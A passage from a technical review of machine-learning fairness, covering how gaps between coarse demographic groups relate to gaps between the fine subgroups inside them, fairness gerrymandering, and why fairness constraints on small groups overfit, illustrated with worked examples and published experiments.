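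A gap can also shrink because the best-off group does worse, which philosophers call levelling down. In the invented table from the first section, the TPRs were 0.75 for Asian Indian, 0.70 for Japanese and 0.45 for Hmong high earners. Raising the Hmong rate to 0.65 would cut the largest gap from 0.30 to 0.10. Lowering the other two rates to 0.55 would also cut it to 0.10, but the classifier would miss 465 more high earners and find no more Hmong ones. Judged by a minimum rate, as in the pessimist's model, this is no improvement, because the worst-off group is no better off.

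The absolute size of a gap also doesn't show its direction. A method that overcorrects, giving the formerly disadvantaged group the highest TPR, can get the same score as one that corrects too little. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of the difference for each pair of groups so that an auditor can see which group the model favours.

Wang and colleagues found that the order of the groups can stay the same even when the gap shrinks a lot. They trained on the income task with four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. GRY cut the max TPR difference from 13.9 to 6.7 percentage points, yet the group with the smallest share of high earners still had the lowest TPR in every trial, and the group with the largest share had the highest. RWT cut the difference to 2.8 points and changed the order somewhat more. The researchers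 worry that small gaps add up if many systems put the same group last.

### Real gaps in an ideal model

A gap can be too large to be chance without the model being at fault. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are graduates. In both groups, 80 percent of graduates and 20 percent of other people have high incomes. With no other information, the most accurate classifier marks graduates positive and everyone else negative. Among 100 people in group A, 64 graduates and 4 others are high earners, so the TPR is 64/68, or 0.94. Among 100 people in group B, 16 graduates and 16 others are high earners, so the TPR is 16/32, or 0.50. More data would not remove this gap of 0.44.

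*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines six ways in which groups' data can differ. The best possible predictor is guaranteed to have equal true and false positive rates across groups in only one of these cases, when the groups differ only in how common the positive label is. High earners, for instance, must have the same mix of features in every group. Even then, the guarantee fails if the model receives the group label as an input.

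This suggests a third possible reason for the census results, besides overfitting and homogeneity. An ideal model with fine labels would give lower scores to people in groups where high incomes are rare, which would lower those groups' TPRs. Finer labels could therefore widen the gaps between fine groups without overfitting, unless the fairness constraint was strong enough to prevent this.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a weighted comparison, which gives some people more weight so that the groups have similar features. In the example, weighting group B so that graduates make up 80 percent of it removes the gap. The classifier treats graduates alike in both groups, though the difference in schooling may itself be unjust. If the dataset is unrepresentative, for instance because people's income affected whether they were included, both the plain and the weighted comparison can mislead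 unless researchers know how people were selected.

### Comparing coarse and fine training fairly

To compare coarse and fine training, researchers need to test both models on the same fine groups and, in each split, on the same people. If a split happens to put many hard-to-recognise Hmong high earners in the test set, both models' gaps will probably grow, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of that bad luck. For each split r, the paired difference is

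d_r = (gap after fine training) − (gap after coarse training).

Suppose each model's gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 across splits and the two gaps have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the gaps, d_r, then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.07 if the models had used unrelated splits. The census study's chart shows a separate interval for each combination of model and labelling, so readers cannot work out the paired differences.

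Pairing does not fully cancel the upward bias when one model's scores vary more than the other's. Researchers should therefore report the gap together with overall accuracy and each group's TPR, with its interval and number of positive cases. Overall accuracy lets readers spot a model that barely distinguishes between people.

Repeated splits also reuse the same people. With 30 percent of the data in each test set, each Hmong high earner appears in about three of every ten test sets. An interval based only on the splits will therefore understate how much the result could change with a new sample of Hmong adults. The American Community Survey runs every year, so researchers could check this by repeating the comparison on data from other years.

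## Does equal treatment of coarse groups carry over to the fine groups inside them?

As the invented table in the first section showed, a coarse group's TPR is a weighted average over the fine groups inside it. An average can stay the same while its parts move a long way apart. If fine group f has n_f positive cases, the classifier finds n_f × TPR(f) of them. Adding these up over a coarse group C and dividing by its total number of positive cases, n_C, gives

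TPR(C) = Σ_f (n_f / n_C) × TPR(f).

The formula also holds for the averaged scores that Wang and colleagues used in place of yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose one coarse group contains two fine groups with 100 positive cases each, and the classifier's TPRs on them are 0.9 and 0.5. It finds 140 of the 200 cases, so the coarse TPR is 0.7. If a second coarse group also has a TPR of 0.7, the gap between the coarse groups is zero and satisfies a constraint on that gap, even though the TPRs of the first two fine groups differ by 0.4. Fine TPRs of 1.0 and 0.4 would also satisfy the constraint.

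Small groups have the least protection. When the coarse TPR is T, a fine group can have a TPR of zero if it contains at most a share 1 − T of the positive cases, because the other groups can make up the difference. At T = 0.7, this is possible for any group with up to 30 percent of the positives. In the invented table, the classifier found 45 of the 100 Hmong high earners. If it missed all of them and found 45 more among the other 2,500 Asian Pacific Islander high earners, the coarse TPR would not change.

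### A limit on the fine gap

The coarse gap does limit the fine gap once the differences inside each coarse group are known. Take a fine group f in coarse group A and a fine group h in coarse group B. Going from one fine rate to the other by way of the two coarse rates gives

|TPR(f) − TPR(h)| ≤ |TPR(f) − TPR(A)| + |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |TPR(B) − TPR(h)|.

Let the spread of a coarse group be the difference between the highest and lowest TPR among its fine groups. The coarse TPR is an average, so it lies somewhere between those two, and no fine group can be further from it than the spread. Therefore

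fine gap ≤ coarse gap + spread of A + spread of B.

For two fine groups inside the same coarse group, the limit is that group's spread and does not depend on the coarse gap. In the invented table, White and Hmong high earners, who belong to different coarse groups, have TPRs of 0.72 and 0.45, a gap of 0.27. Their limit is 0.005 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.305, where the last term is 0 because the table does not divide the White group.

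If both spreads are 0.02 and the coarse gap is 0.01, no two fine groups can differ by more than 0.05. A developer then gains little from putting fine labels in the constraint, and leaving them out avoids estimating a separate rate for every small group. But if one spread is 0.30, removing the coarse gap still leaves a fine gap of 0.30. The gap reported in the census experiment under the coarsest labels was a spread of this kind.

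The spread is zero in the ideal case that Pfohl and colleagues identified, where every fine group's positive cases have the same mix of features and the model does not see the fine label. How close real groups come to this case has to be measured. The spread also depends on the classifier, so a spread that is small before a developer adds a constraint may not stay small afterwards.

### Fairness gerrymandering

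Coarse groups can also overlap, as when a constraint covers men and women and, separately, Black and White people. Kearns and colleagues use an extreme example of this to introduce fairness gerrymandering, which they name after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In the example, race and gender each have two values, and all four combinations are equally common. The classifier accepts every Black man and every White woman, and rejects everyone else.

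| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have the same rate of positive decisions, and so do Black and White people. If the true labels are random and unrelated to race and gender, each group's TPR equals its rate of positive decisions. A constraint on each attribute alone would therefore be satisfied, even though the gap between Black men and Black women is as large as possible.

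This can happen without anyone intending it, because training under a coarse constraint searches for the lowest error among classifiers whose coarse rates match, and the most accurate way to match them may widen a fine gap. Suppose coarse group A has a TPR of 0.7. Coarse group B has a TPR of 0.6 and contains two fine groups, B1 at 0.7 and B2 at 0.5, with 100 positive cases each. To match A, the classifier must find 20 more positive cases in B. Each one adds 2 false positives if it is found in B1 and 4 if it is found in B2, perhaps because positive cases are rarer in B2. Finding all 20 in B2 would bring both fine groups to 0.7 and close every gap, but it would add 80 false positives. Finding them all in B1 adds only 40, so training selects that option. The fine TPRs are then 0.9 and 0.5, as in the first example, and the gap between them has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. This requires features,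 such as place of birth, that let the model distinguish B1 from B2 to some extent.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) contains a more general result. It measures how unequally a classifier treats individuals and splits the total into a between-group part and a within-group part. Group fairness constraints act only on the between-group part. If the classifier with the least total inequality at a given level of accuracy does not also have the least between-group inequality, then minimising only the between-group part increases the within-group part enough to raise the total. Finer labels move inequality from the within-group part to the between-group part, where a constraint can act on it. If every person is a separate group, no inequality remains within groups.

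### What coarse constraints left behind on real data

In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) tested coarse and fine constraints on the COMPAS court records. Some earlier fairness methods had reduced ethnicity to Caucasian and non-Caucasian, so the researchers first trained a model with a penalty on the difference between those two groups. The groups' average predicted rates of reoffending moved closer together, but differences remained among the finer ethnic groups, which include African-American, Hispanic and Asian defendants, and between men and women. When the researchers applied the penalty to all the ethnic categories and the other protected attributes together, the averages became more alike across all the groups and across combinations of gender and ethnicity. They acknowledge that such penalties reduce accuracy somewhat.

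In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test of whether gerrymandering occurs in practice. They trained classifiers on four datasets with between 3 and 18 protected attributes, using two methods. The first, a version of the reductions algorithm that Wang and colleagues called RDC, constrained only the groups defined by single attributes. The second, the game between Learner and Auditor that Wang and colleagues called GRY, constrained a very large collection of groups defined by weighted combinations of the attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues then searched both sets of classifiers for the group with the most unfair false positive rate, multiplying each group's gap by its size.

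On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute constraints left considerably more unfairness in the finer groups than GRY did. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, they worked almost as well. Having few protected attributes does not by itself explain this result, because the law student data has four, while the Adult census data has three and showed a large difference between the methods. On every dataset except one about school students, tightening the single-attribute constraints also reduced unfairness in the finer groups, though by less than GRY did.

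The remaining unfairness can be substantial. On data about 1,994 American communities, the unconstrained classifier for predicting a high rate of violent crime had a size-weighted unfairness of 0.026. That could mean a 26-percentage-point difference in false positive rate for a group making up a tenth of the data. GRY reduced the unfairness to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

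Kearns and colleagues trained and tested on the same records. This suits the question here, because any unfairness they found was present in the same data the constraint was applied to, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of overfitting. Their figures probably understate unfairness to small groups, because the measure gives those groups less weight and the search can miss the worst-treated group.

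Evaluating a model on single attributes can miss unequal treatment of their intersections, just as constraining it on single attributes can. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports TPR gaps for each attribute separately and acknowledges that a model could have equal rates on every attribute "while serving a small intersection badly".

### From fine groups to coarse ones

Equal treatment of fine groups does carry over to the coarse groups that contain them. A coarse group's TPR is a weighted average of the TPRs of its fine groups, so if every fine TPR lies between 0.68 and 0.72, every coarse TPR does too. The coarse gap therefore can't exceed the largest fine gap, whatever the group sizes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proves this for differential fairness, which compares groups by the ratio of their rates. A classifier that satisfies the definition at level ε for every combination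 of gender, race and nationality also satisfies it at level ε for gender alone, or for gender and nationality together.

The same paper illustrates the theorem with university admissions, using figures adapted from a well-known medical example.

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (0.931) | 234 of 270 (0.867) | 0.882 |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (0.730) | 55 of 80 (0.688) | 0.720 |
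| Both | 273 of 350 (0.780) | 289 of 350 (0.826) | |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, where the admission rate is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The theorem still holds, since ε is 1.51 for the four combinations of race and gender, 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender. The theorem limits the size of a coarse gap, but that gap can point in the opposite direction to the fine ones.

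The theorem saves a lot of work when there are many attributes. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 groups at the finest level, and 59,048 if we also count every coarser group, such as all women or all Black women regardless of their other attributes. A developer who keeps the gaps small among the 1,024 finest groups does not need to check the coarser ones.

This works only if the measure gives small groups full weight. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* how it fails for the size-weighted measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed. The paper's example has two attributes, a and b, and ten people in each of the four combinations.

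| Group | People | Positive predictions | Rate | Distance from overall rate × share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |

The overall rate is 0.5, so the size-weighted unfairness of the fine groups is 0.1, and a developer who allows up to 0.1 would accept the classifier. But the rate is 0.9 for people with a = 0 and 0.1 for people with a = 1. These two coarse groups are each 0.4 away from the overall rate and 0.8 away from each other.

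Kim and colleagues conclude that fairness for subgroups does not always imply fairness for single attributes. The example does not contradict the theorem, because the fine groups' rates also differ by 0.8 before weighting. The score is low only because it is weighted by group size. If each coarse group contained ten equally sized fine groups instead of two, the score would fall to 0.02 even if the classifier treated people the same way.

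One remedy is to constrain the coarse groups as well. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026), which studies clustering instead of classification, uses the larger of the fine gap and the coarse gap as its measure. This would change nothing for an unweighted TPR gap, because the fine gap is always at least as large as the coarse gap. Kim and colleagues tested the remedy by training their method with and without the single-attribute groups in the constraint. Leaving those groups out could make the single-attribute gaps worse even when the size-weighted measure for the fine groups was satisfactory. Their method also leaves fine groups below a minimum size out of the constraint, so a coarse gap can remain because those groups still count towards the coarse average.

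### Estimating fine gaps from single attributes

The gerrymandering example shows that single-attribute gaps alone put no limit on the gaps between combinations of attributes. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, asked what else a developer would need to know to bound the gaps between combinations. They asked because, with ten or more attributes, some combinations may have no members in the data, even though each attribute on its own has plenty.

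They compare groups by the logarithm of the ratio of their rates. Applied to TPRs, their simplest result needs two conditions, both about people with a positive true label. The attributes must be statistically independent of one another among all these people, and also among those whom the classifier marks positive. Then the TPR of any combination follows from the single-attribute rates:

TPR(a₁, …, a_d) = TPR × Π_k [TPR(a_k) / TPR],

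where TPR without brackets is the overall rate. The largest log ratio between any two combinations is then the sum of the largest log ratios for the separate attributes, which means that the ratios themselves multiply. Suppose the overall TPR is 0.648, and that the rate is 0.72 for men and for White people and 0.576 for women and for Black people. The formula gives 0.80 for White men and 0.512 for Black women. Each attribute on its own has a ratio of 1.25, but the ratio between these two combinations is 1.56. Even in this favourable case, then, small gaps compound. Eight attributes with a ratio of 1.1 each would produce a ratio of about 2.1 between the best-served and worst-served combinations.

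The second condition matters as much as the first. Molina and Loiseau describe a milder form of gerrymandering in which the classifier accepts 75 percent of people in two attribute combinations and 25 percent in the other two. The attributes are independent in the population, and every single-attribute acceptance rate is 50 percent, so the formula predicts no gap. But the higher acceptance rate is actually three times the lower one. The attributes are not independent among accepted people, because knowing one helps predict the other.

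Their main version of the result covers both outcomes, and so also requires independence among people who receive a no. In a yes-or-no classifier, only one attribute could then have any gap at all, since two attributes that were each linked to the prediction would be linked to each other through it. Molina and Loiseau accept that such conditions almost never hold exactly, and they derive a bound for the general case. It applies to a random comparison, in which one draws a prediction and then two groups, each in proportion to its share of the people who receive that prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log ratio between the two groups is no larger than

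(sum of the single-attribute log ratios) + 2√2 × s* / √δ.

The sum is the same as in the independent case, calculated for the outcome that makes it larger. s* measures how far the attributes are from satisfying the two independence conditions, and is zero when they hold. A developer can estimate s* from the whole dataset, even if some combinations of attributes contain few people.

At δ = 0.1, the value Molina and Loiseau used in their experiments, the extra term is about 8.9 × s*, so an s* of only 0.1 adds 0.89 to the log ratio and multiplies the permitted ratio by 2.4. The bound also leaves out up to a tenth of comparisons. Because larger groups are drawn more often, these could include every comparison that involves a very small group. Molina and Loiseau criticise size-weighted measures for failing to protect minorities, and their own bound has a similar weakness, although a developer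 can choose δ and see how much of the population is left uncovered. A smaller δ covers more people but loosens the bound further.

They tested these results on about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, with a classifier that predicted poverty. They chose 12 sets of eight attributes, such as sex, Hispanic origin and not speaking English at home, for which every combination had enough data to calculate the true value. The sum of single-attribute log ratios was reasonably close to the true value on average. The bound was far above it, and they call their bounds "not very effective". The sum became a better estimate when they merged attributes where the data allowed, for instance by treating two attributes as one with four values.

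The sum can also fail badly. On artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated rates, it was close to zero whatever the true gaps were, because each single-attribute rate averaged over 512 combinations and the differences cancelled out. The sum is therefore a useful estimate where attributes act more or less separately, but it may be wrong elsewhere. It also doesn't help with differences inside a single category like Asian Pacific Islander. Black women belong to two coarse groups, and each gives some information about them, but Hmong people appear in the racial categories only as part of one, so the spread inside that group has to be measured directly.

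All of these relations concern true rates, or the rates in one fixed dataset. If a developer equalises the fine TPRs in the training data, the true TPRs may still differ, because finite samples add a second error, the difference between each group's measured rate and its true one. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on this error that depends mainly on the size of the smallest group in the constraint.

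## Why does a fairness constraint on a small group fail on new data?

A fairness constraint limits the gaps between groups measured on the training data. When a group is small, chance variation may make these measured gaps far from the true ones. Training adds to the problem because it searches through many classifiers for one with a small measured gap, which makes it more likely to select one that looks fair by luck. The gap can then be larger on new data than on the training data, which is called fairness overfitting.

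### How a search finds lucky classifiers

Suppose a large group has a TPR of 0.7 and the constraint allows a small group's TPR to differ from it by at most 0.05. The small group has 15 positive cases in the training data, about the fewest possible in the census experiment. A classifier then satisfies the constraint only if it correctly classifies 10 or 11 of them. A classifier whose true TPR for the group is 0.5 will do so by chance about 13 percent of the time. If training compares ten unrelated classifiers like this, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one satisfies the constraint, although all ten have a true gap of 0.2. With 150 positive cases, the chance that at least one of the ten satisfies it is about 0.1 percent.

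In practice, training adjusts one model in small steps rather than comparing unrelated classifiers, and each version makes nearly the same decisions as the one before. But a model with many parameters can still reach a huge number of different classifiers, which gives it many chances to fit a small group's sample by luck.

Minimising error also favours classifiers that meet the constraint on the training data by luck. To find more of a small group's positive cases in general, a model usually has to mark more of its members positive, including some whose true label is negative, which adds to the error. Changing the decisions for only a few people can avoid those mistakes. If the model finds 7 of the group's 15 positive training cases and needs 10, it might learn to predict high incomes for Cambodian dental assistants in their forties, because three of the people it missed fit that description.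 This rule closes the gap on the training data but may not help anyone in the next sample.

A penalty also gives these few people a lot of weight. In the objective from the first section, average loss + λ × (largest TPR gap), with 15,000 people and λ = 1, each person's loss has a weight of 1/15,000. If the TPR is an average score, each of the small group's 15 positive cases has a weight of 1/15 in that group's TPR. When that group sets the largest gap, a change in one of these scores therefore counts roughly a thousand times more through the penalty than through the loss. In a group with 1,500 positive cases, it would count about ten times more.

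### Noise in the test can look the same

None of this applies to a classifier fixed before seeing the data, for which noise makes the largest measured gap too large on average. Training reverses that bias on the training data because it selects for a small gap.

A larger gap on test data than on training data is therefore not proof of overfitting. Test sets are usually smaller than training sets, so sampling noise inflates their largest measured gap more. In the earlier example of ten groups with equal TPRs, a fixed classifier would have a largest measured gap of 0.14 on a training set with 100 positive cases per group and 0.26 on a test set with 30 per group.

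*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports both problems. The study gave each group its own cut-off in eight evaluations, including ones in criminal justice, lending and healthcare. It measured the largest difference between groups in the share of people the classifier marks positive. This gap started above 0.2 in 14 combinations of model and dataset, and the constraint seemed to widen it in five of them.

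Tiny test groups explain four of the five cases. The COMPAS test set, for example, had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. With logistic regression, the constraint appeared to widen the gap from 0.545 to 0.714. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed only those eight people, the constraint narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. In the fifth case, the constraint did fail on new data, because the model had memorised the records used to set the cut-offs.

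### When a model memorises its training data

A flexible enough model can classify every training example correctly. Every group's training TPR is then 1 and all the gaps are zero, so a penalty on the gap no longer influences the model, however large the gap may be on new data.

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) documented this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using MinDiff, a penalty that pushes the scores of two groups closer together. In a network large enough to fit all the training data, the loss and the gap in false negative rates (which equals the TPR gap) both reached zero on that data after about 20,000 steps, and learning stopped. On test data, the penalty made almost no difference to the network's error or gap. MinDiff worked only in networks too small to memorise the training data.

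A small group is easier to memorise than a large one. A network that cannot memorise 15,000 people may still be able to memorise 15 of them, especially when a penalty gives those 15 so much influence. In a related experiment in *FRAPPE* (2023), where very few people had group labels, MinDiff's training gap vanished while its test gap kept growing.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had already warned about this problem in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and measured the difference in AUC between men and women. They tried penalising the difference in average loss, the differences in true and false positive rates ("equalised odds"), and the difference in positive predictions ("disparate impact"). The table shows the AUC gaps, averaged over the five conditions.

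| Training | Gap on training data | Gap on validation data | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The training gap was close to zero even without a penalty, so the penalties had almost no gap to reduce. The experiment is good evidence that they had little effect. Two of them produced larger test gaps than the baseline, but this is weak evidence of harm, because the test set contained only 234 images and the gaps hardly differ on the validation set of about 45,000. The equal-loss penalty, the only one to reduce the test gap, also widened gaps between age groups, which is a case of fairness gerrymandering.

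Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to the validation images, which the network had not memorised, but the AUC gap did not shrink even on those images. They suggest that the penalties were poor proxies for the AUC gap, a problem that more data would not solve.

Their face recognition experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. They trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin, because the ordinary network recognised women less accurately than men. On new photographs of people from the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On people not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7 to 85.7 percent. This test used 9,177 images of 1,000 people, so chance is a less likely explanation than in the X-ray test.

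The training data for that experiment included more than 5,000 women, so a flexible enough model can overfit on fairness even when the group is not small. The network need not be large either, since *FIFA* (2022) found that fairness generalised poorly in ordinary models of all sizes.

More recently, Narla showed that the effect of a fairness constraint depends heavily on whether the model has memorised the data used to set it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly classified 99.6 percent of its training records from a survey of healthcare use. Setting each racial group's cut-off on those same records widened the test gap from 0.089 to 0.253. Setting the cut-offs on a quarter of the training data, held out from the forest, narrowed the gap from 0.086 to 0.037. The same change also worked in the fifth case mentioned above, a random forest trained on data from a few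 hundred students, where the gap had grown from 0.235 to 0.363 but fell to 0.007 with held-out data.

Wang and colleagues expected post-processing to benefit more from fine labels because it learns only one or two numbers per group. The random forest results indicate that those numbers should come from data the model has not memorised. But holding data back made the improvement smaller in all four comparisons that used logistic regression or another tree-based method, both of which were less prone to memorising.

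### A bound on how far the gap can grow

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on fairness overfitting that covers every classifier the training could choose. They compare each group's predictions with those for everyone outside it and take the largest difference as the gap. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, every classifier satisfies

true gap − training gap ≤ 4R + 2B × √( 2 log(2nK) / n_min ).

Here n is the number of people in the training data, K is the number of groups, and n_min is the size of the smallest group. If one group contains more than half of the data, n_min may instead be the number of people outside that group. B is the largest possible value of the compared quantity, which is 1 for scores between 0 and 1.

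The square-root term accounts for sampling noise and, like a standard error, shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. Each extra group adds another chance of an unlucky sample, but the number of groups, K, is inside a logarithm, so adding groups has a much weaker effect than making them smaller. The n inside the logarithm comes from requiring the guarantee to fail with probability at most 1/n.

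R covers the search. It is the Rademacher complexity of the available classifiers, which measures how well they can fit pure noise. To calculate it, toss a coin for each of n_min people and write down σ_i = +1 for heads or −1 for tails. Then find the classifier with the largest value of

(1/n_min) × Σ_i σ_i × (score of person i),

and average that value over many rounds of tosses. If only one classifier is available, the average is zero, because its scores can't adapt to the coins. If the classifiers can produce any pattern of scores, the best one gives 1 to everyone with heads and 0 to everyone else, so the average is 1/2. The term 4R is then 2, which is larger than any possible gap, and the bound guarantees nothing. A classifier chosen in advance therefore faces only the square-root term, while a trained one faces both.

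Kim and colleagues show that R also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_min for linear models and neural networks with limits on their weights. Ignoring log n, the whole bound is then of order √(log K / n_min).

The next table applies the square-root term to the first section's invented population of 10,000 White people and 5,000 Asian Pacific Islanders. It keeps the White group whole and splits the other group in two ways.

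| Labels for the 5,000 | Groups in total | Smallest group | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 2 | 5,000 | 0.13 |
| Ten equal groups | 11 | 500 | 0.45 |
| Ten unequal groups | 11 | 100 | 1.01 |

Splitting the 5,000 people into ten groups, the smallest with 100 members, makes the term 7.6 times larger. The smaller group size contributes a factor of √50, or about 7.1, while the increase from 2 to 11 groups contributes a factor of only 1.07. An even split would increase the term much less than one that leaves a tiny group.

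The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it is better for judging how the risk changes than for predicting an actual gap. A term of 1.01 rules out nothing, because no gap between scores can exceed 1. By comparison, two standard errors for a single fixed classifier with a rate of 0.7 in a group of 100 are about 0.09. The bound also applies to predictions for everyone in a group, whereas a version of it for the TPR would count only positive cases.

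A related result in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) gives each group its own limit. For every available classifier, the difference between group i's training error and its true error is, with high probability, at most of order

√( (log(1/δ) + d log n_i) / n_i ),

where n_i is the group's size and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Under this result, a tiny group leaves the estimates for large groups almost as reliable as before. But a constraint on the largest gap depends on every group, including the one with the least reliable estimate.

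Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by group size, so their guarantee depends on the total amount of data rather than on the size of each group. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* uses an unweighted measure, and its guarantee requires a reasonable number of people in every group.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues are consistent with the bound. They varied the minimum size a group needed to enter the constraint, then compared large, medium and small groups. Large groups were consistently treated fairly, while medium groups needed a moderate minimum for fair treatment. Small groups could be treated unfairly even when the minimum was low enough to include them. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against constraining the smallest groups. In the data on American communities, 18 attributes produced 1,180 groups with at least one member, and all but five contained at most 1 percent of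 the records.

### Measuring the effect of training alone

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define the problem in a way that separates it from test noise. Their main measure compares the average scores of two groups with n₀ and n₁ members:

gap = | (sum of scores in group 0)/(n₀ + 2) − (sum of scores in group 1)/(n₁ + 2) |.

The added 2s prevent division by zero if a group is empty. The fairness generalisation error is the average gap on new datasets of the same size, minus the gap on the training data, averaged over possible training sets. For a classifier fixed before seeing the data, this error is zero, because noise inflates the gap equally on average in datasets of the same size. A nonzero error must therefore come from how training used the data.

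In its simplest form, and with the group sizes held fixed, their bound on this error is

√( (n/2) × [1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)]² × I ).

The expression in square brackets is the most that the gap can change when one person in the data is replaced by another. For 1,000 people in two equal groups, it is 0.004. For groups of 970 and 30, it is 0.032, about eight times as large. The bound grows by the same factor if I, the mutual information between the trained model and the training data, stays the same. I measures how much can be learned about the training data from the model. It is zero if the model does not depend on the data, and it can be large for a network that memorises the data.

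The bound multiplies how much one person can affect the fairness measure by how much the model has learned about individuals. For measures that also depend on the true label, such as equalised odds, the researchers divide people by both group and label, and the smallest of the four sets determines the size term.

They tested this on the COMPAS court records with gender as the group label. For each training size, they drew 21 samples of twice that size and split each into equal training and test halves in 50 ways, giving 1,050 runs. They compared unconstrained training with three regularisers, which are penalties added to the loss. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average scores, while HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalise broader kinds of statistical dependence on gender.

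All four methods overfitted, especially when data were scarce. Compared with unconstrained training, some regularisers slightly reduced the generalisation error, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it. A regulariser can double the generalisation error and still make the classifier fairer on new data. For example, if it lowers the training gap from 0.10 to 0.02 and the test gap from 0.11 to 0.04, the generalisation error (the difference between the two gaps) rises from 0.01 to 0.02.

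More training data clearly narrowed the test gap between men and women in only one of four comparisons. With DiffDP, the gap fell from 0.056 with 250 training records to 0.026 with 2,500, though some of this fall may be due to less noise, because the test sets grew too. Over the same range, the gap stayed at about 0.10 with HSIC and between 0.13 and 0.14 with Prejudice Remover. On the larger Adult dataset, DiffDP's gap was 0.038 with both 7,500 and 20,000 records. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the gaps that did not shrink with more data.

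Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each gender, since their bound is lowest when the groups are equal in size. This cut DiffDP's test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 with 2,500 records, but only from 0.056 to 0.042 with 250. They see this as support for their theory, but balanced batches don't change n₀ or n₁. They only show the model the same people from the smaller group more often. The benefit was also smallest with the fewest records, so the technique may mainly help close the gap on the training data, with less effect on overfitting.

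### Constraints that rest on a few hundred examples

Earlier experiments had linked poor results to small groups. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained a linear model on the Adult dataset, requiring the TPR of each of four overlapping groups (Black people, White people, women and men) to be at least 95 percent of the overall TPR. They reported the worst violation, which is how far the worst-off group fell below this limit.

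Without constraints, the fairness violation was 0.080 on the training data and 0.056 on the test data. One constrained version reduced the training violation to 0.018, but its test violation was still 0.056. Cotter and colleagues partly blame the small number of Black high earners, with 345 in the training set, 42 in the validation set and 179 in the test set. The model had 123 parameters, so the training set had fewer than three Black high earners per parameter.

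That result could also be mostly test noise. The violation rose by 0.038 between training and test, and the standard error for a TPR of about 0.6 with 179 positive cases is 0.037. Eleven other constrained versions tried on the same data all had a smaller test violation than the unconstrained model. A group this small evidently makes results less reliable, but it did not make the constraint useless.

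In a harder task from Google, the network had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business. It had to find at least 95 percent of the true matches in each of 16 countries, some of which had very little data, and meet similar requirements for chains and for other businesses. In the eight constrained versions that calculated violations from actual yes-or-no decisions, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing.

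The unconstrained network's violation also rose by 0.063, from 0.173 to 0.236, while the increases for the eight constrained versions ranged from 0.059 to 0.103. Much of the growth therefore came from ordinary overfitting and the noise in a smaller test set rather than from the constraints. All eight versions still had smaller test violations than the unconstrained network, so the constraints helped, although far less than the training figures suggested.

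Four other versions replaced the yes-or-no decisions with a smoother approximation. This made the constraint stricter, which left a safety margin for new data. Their test violations were at most 0.042, but they made mistakes on 25 to 34 percent of the test pairs, compared with 17 to 21 percent for the other eight.

The problem nearly disappeared in another Google task with far more data, which had about 1.3 million training examples and constraints for ten regions. The violation rose by at most about 0.013 between training and testing in every constrained version. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reported in a companion paper, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, that enforcing constraints on separate data made them hold up better on new data.

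### Few experiments vary the labels themselves

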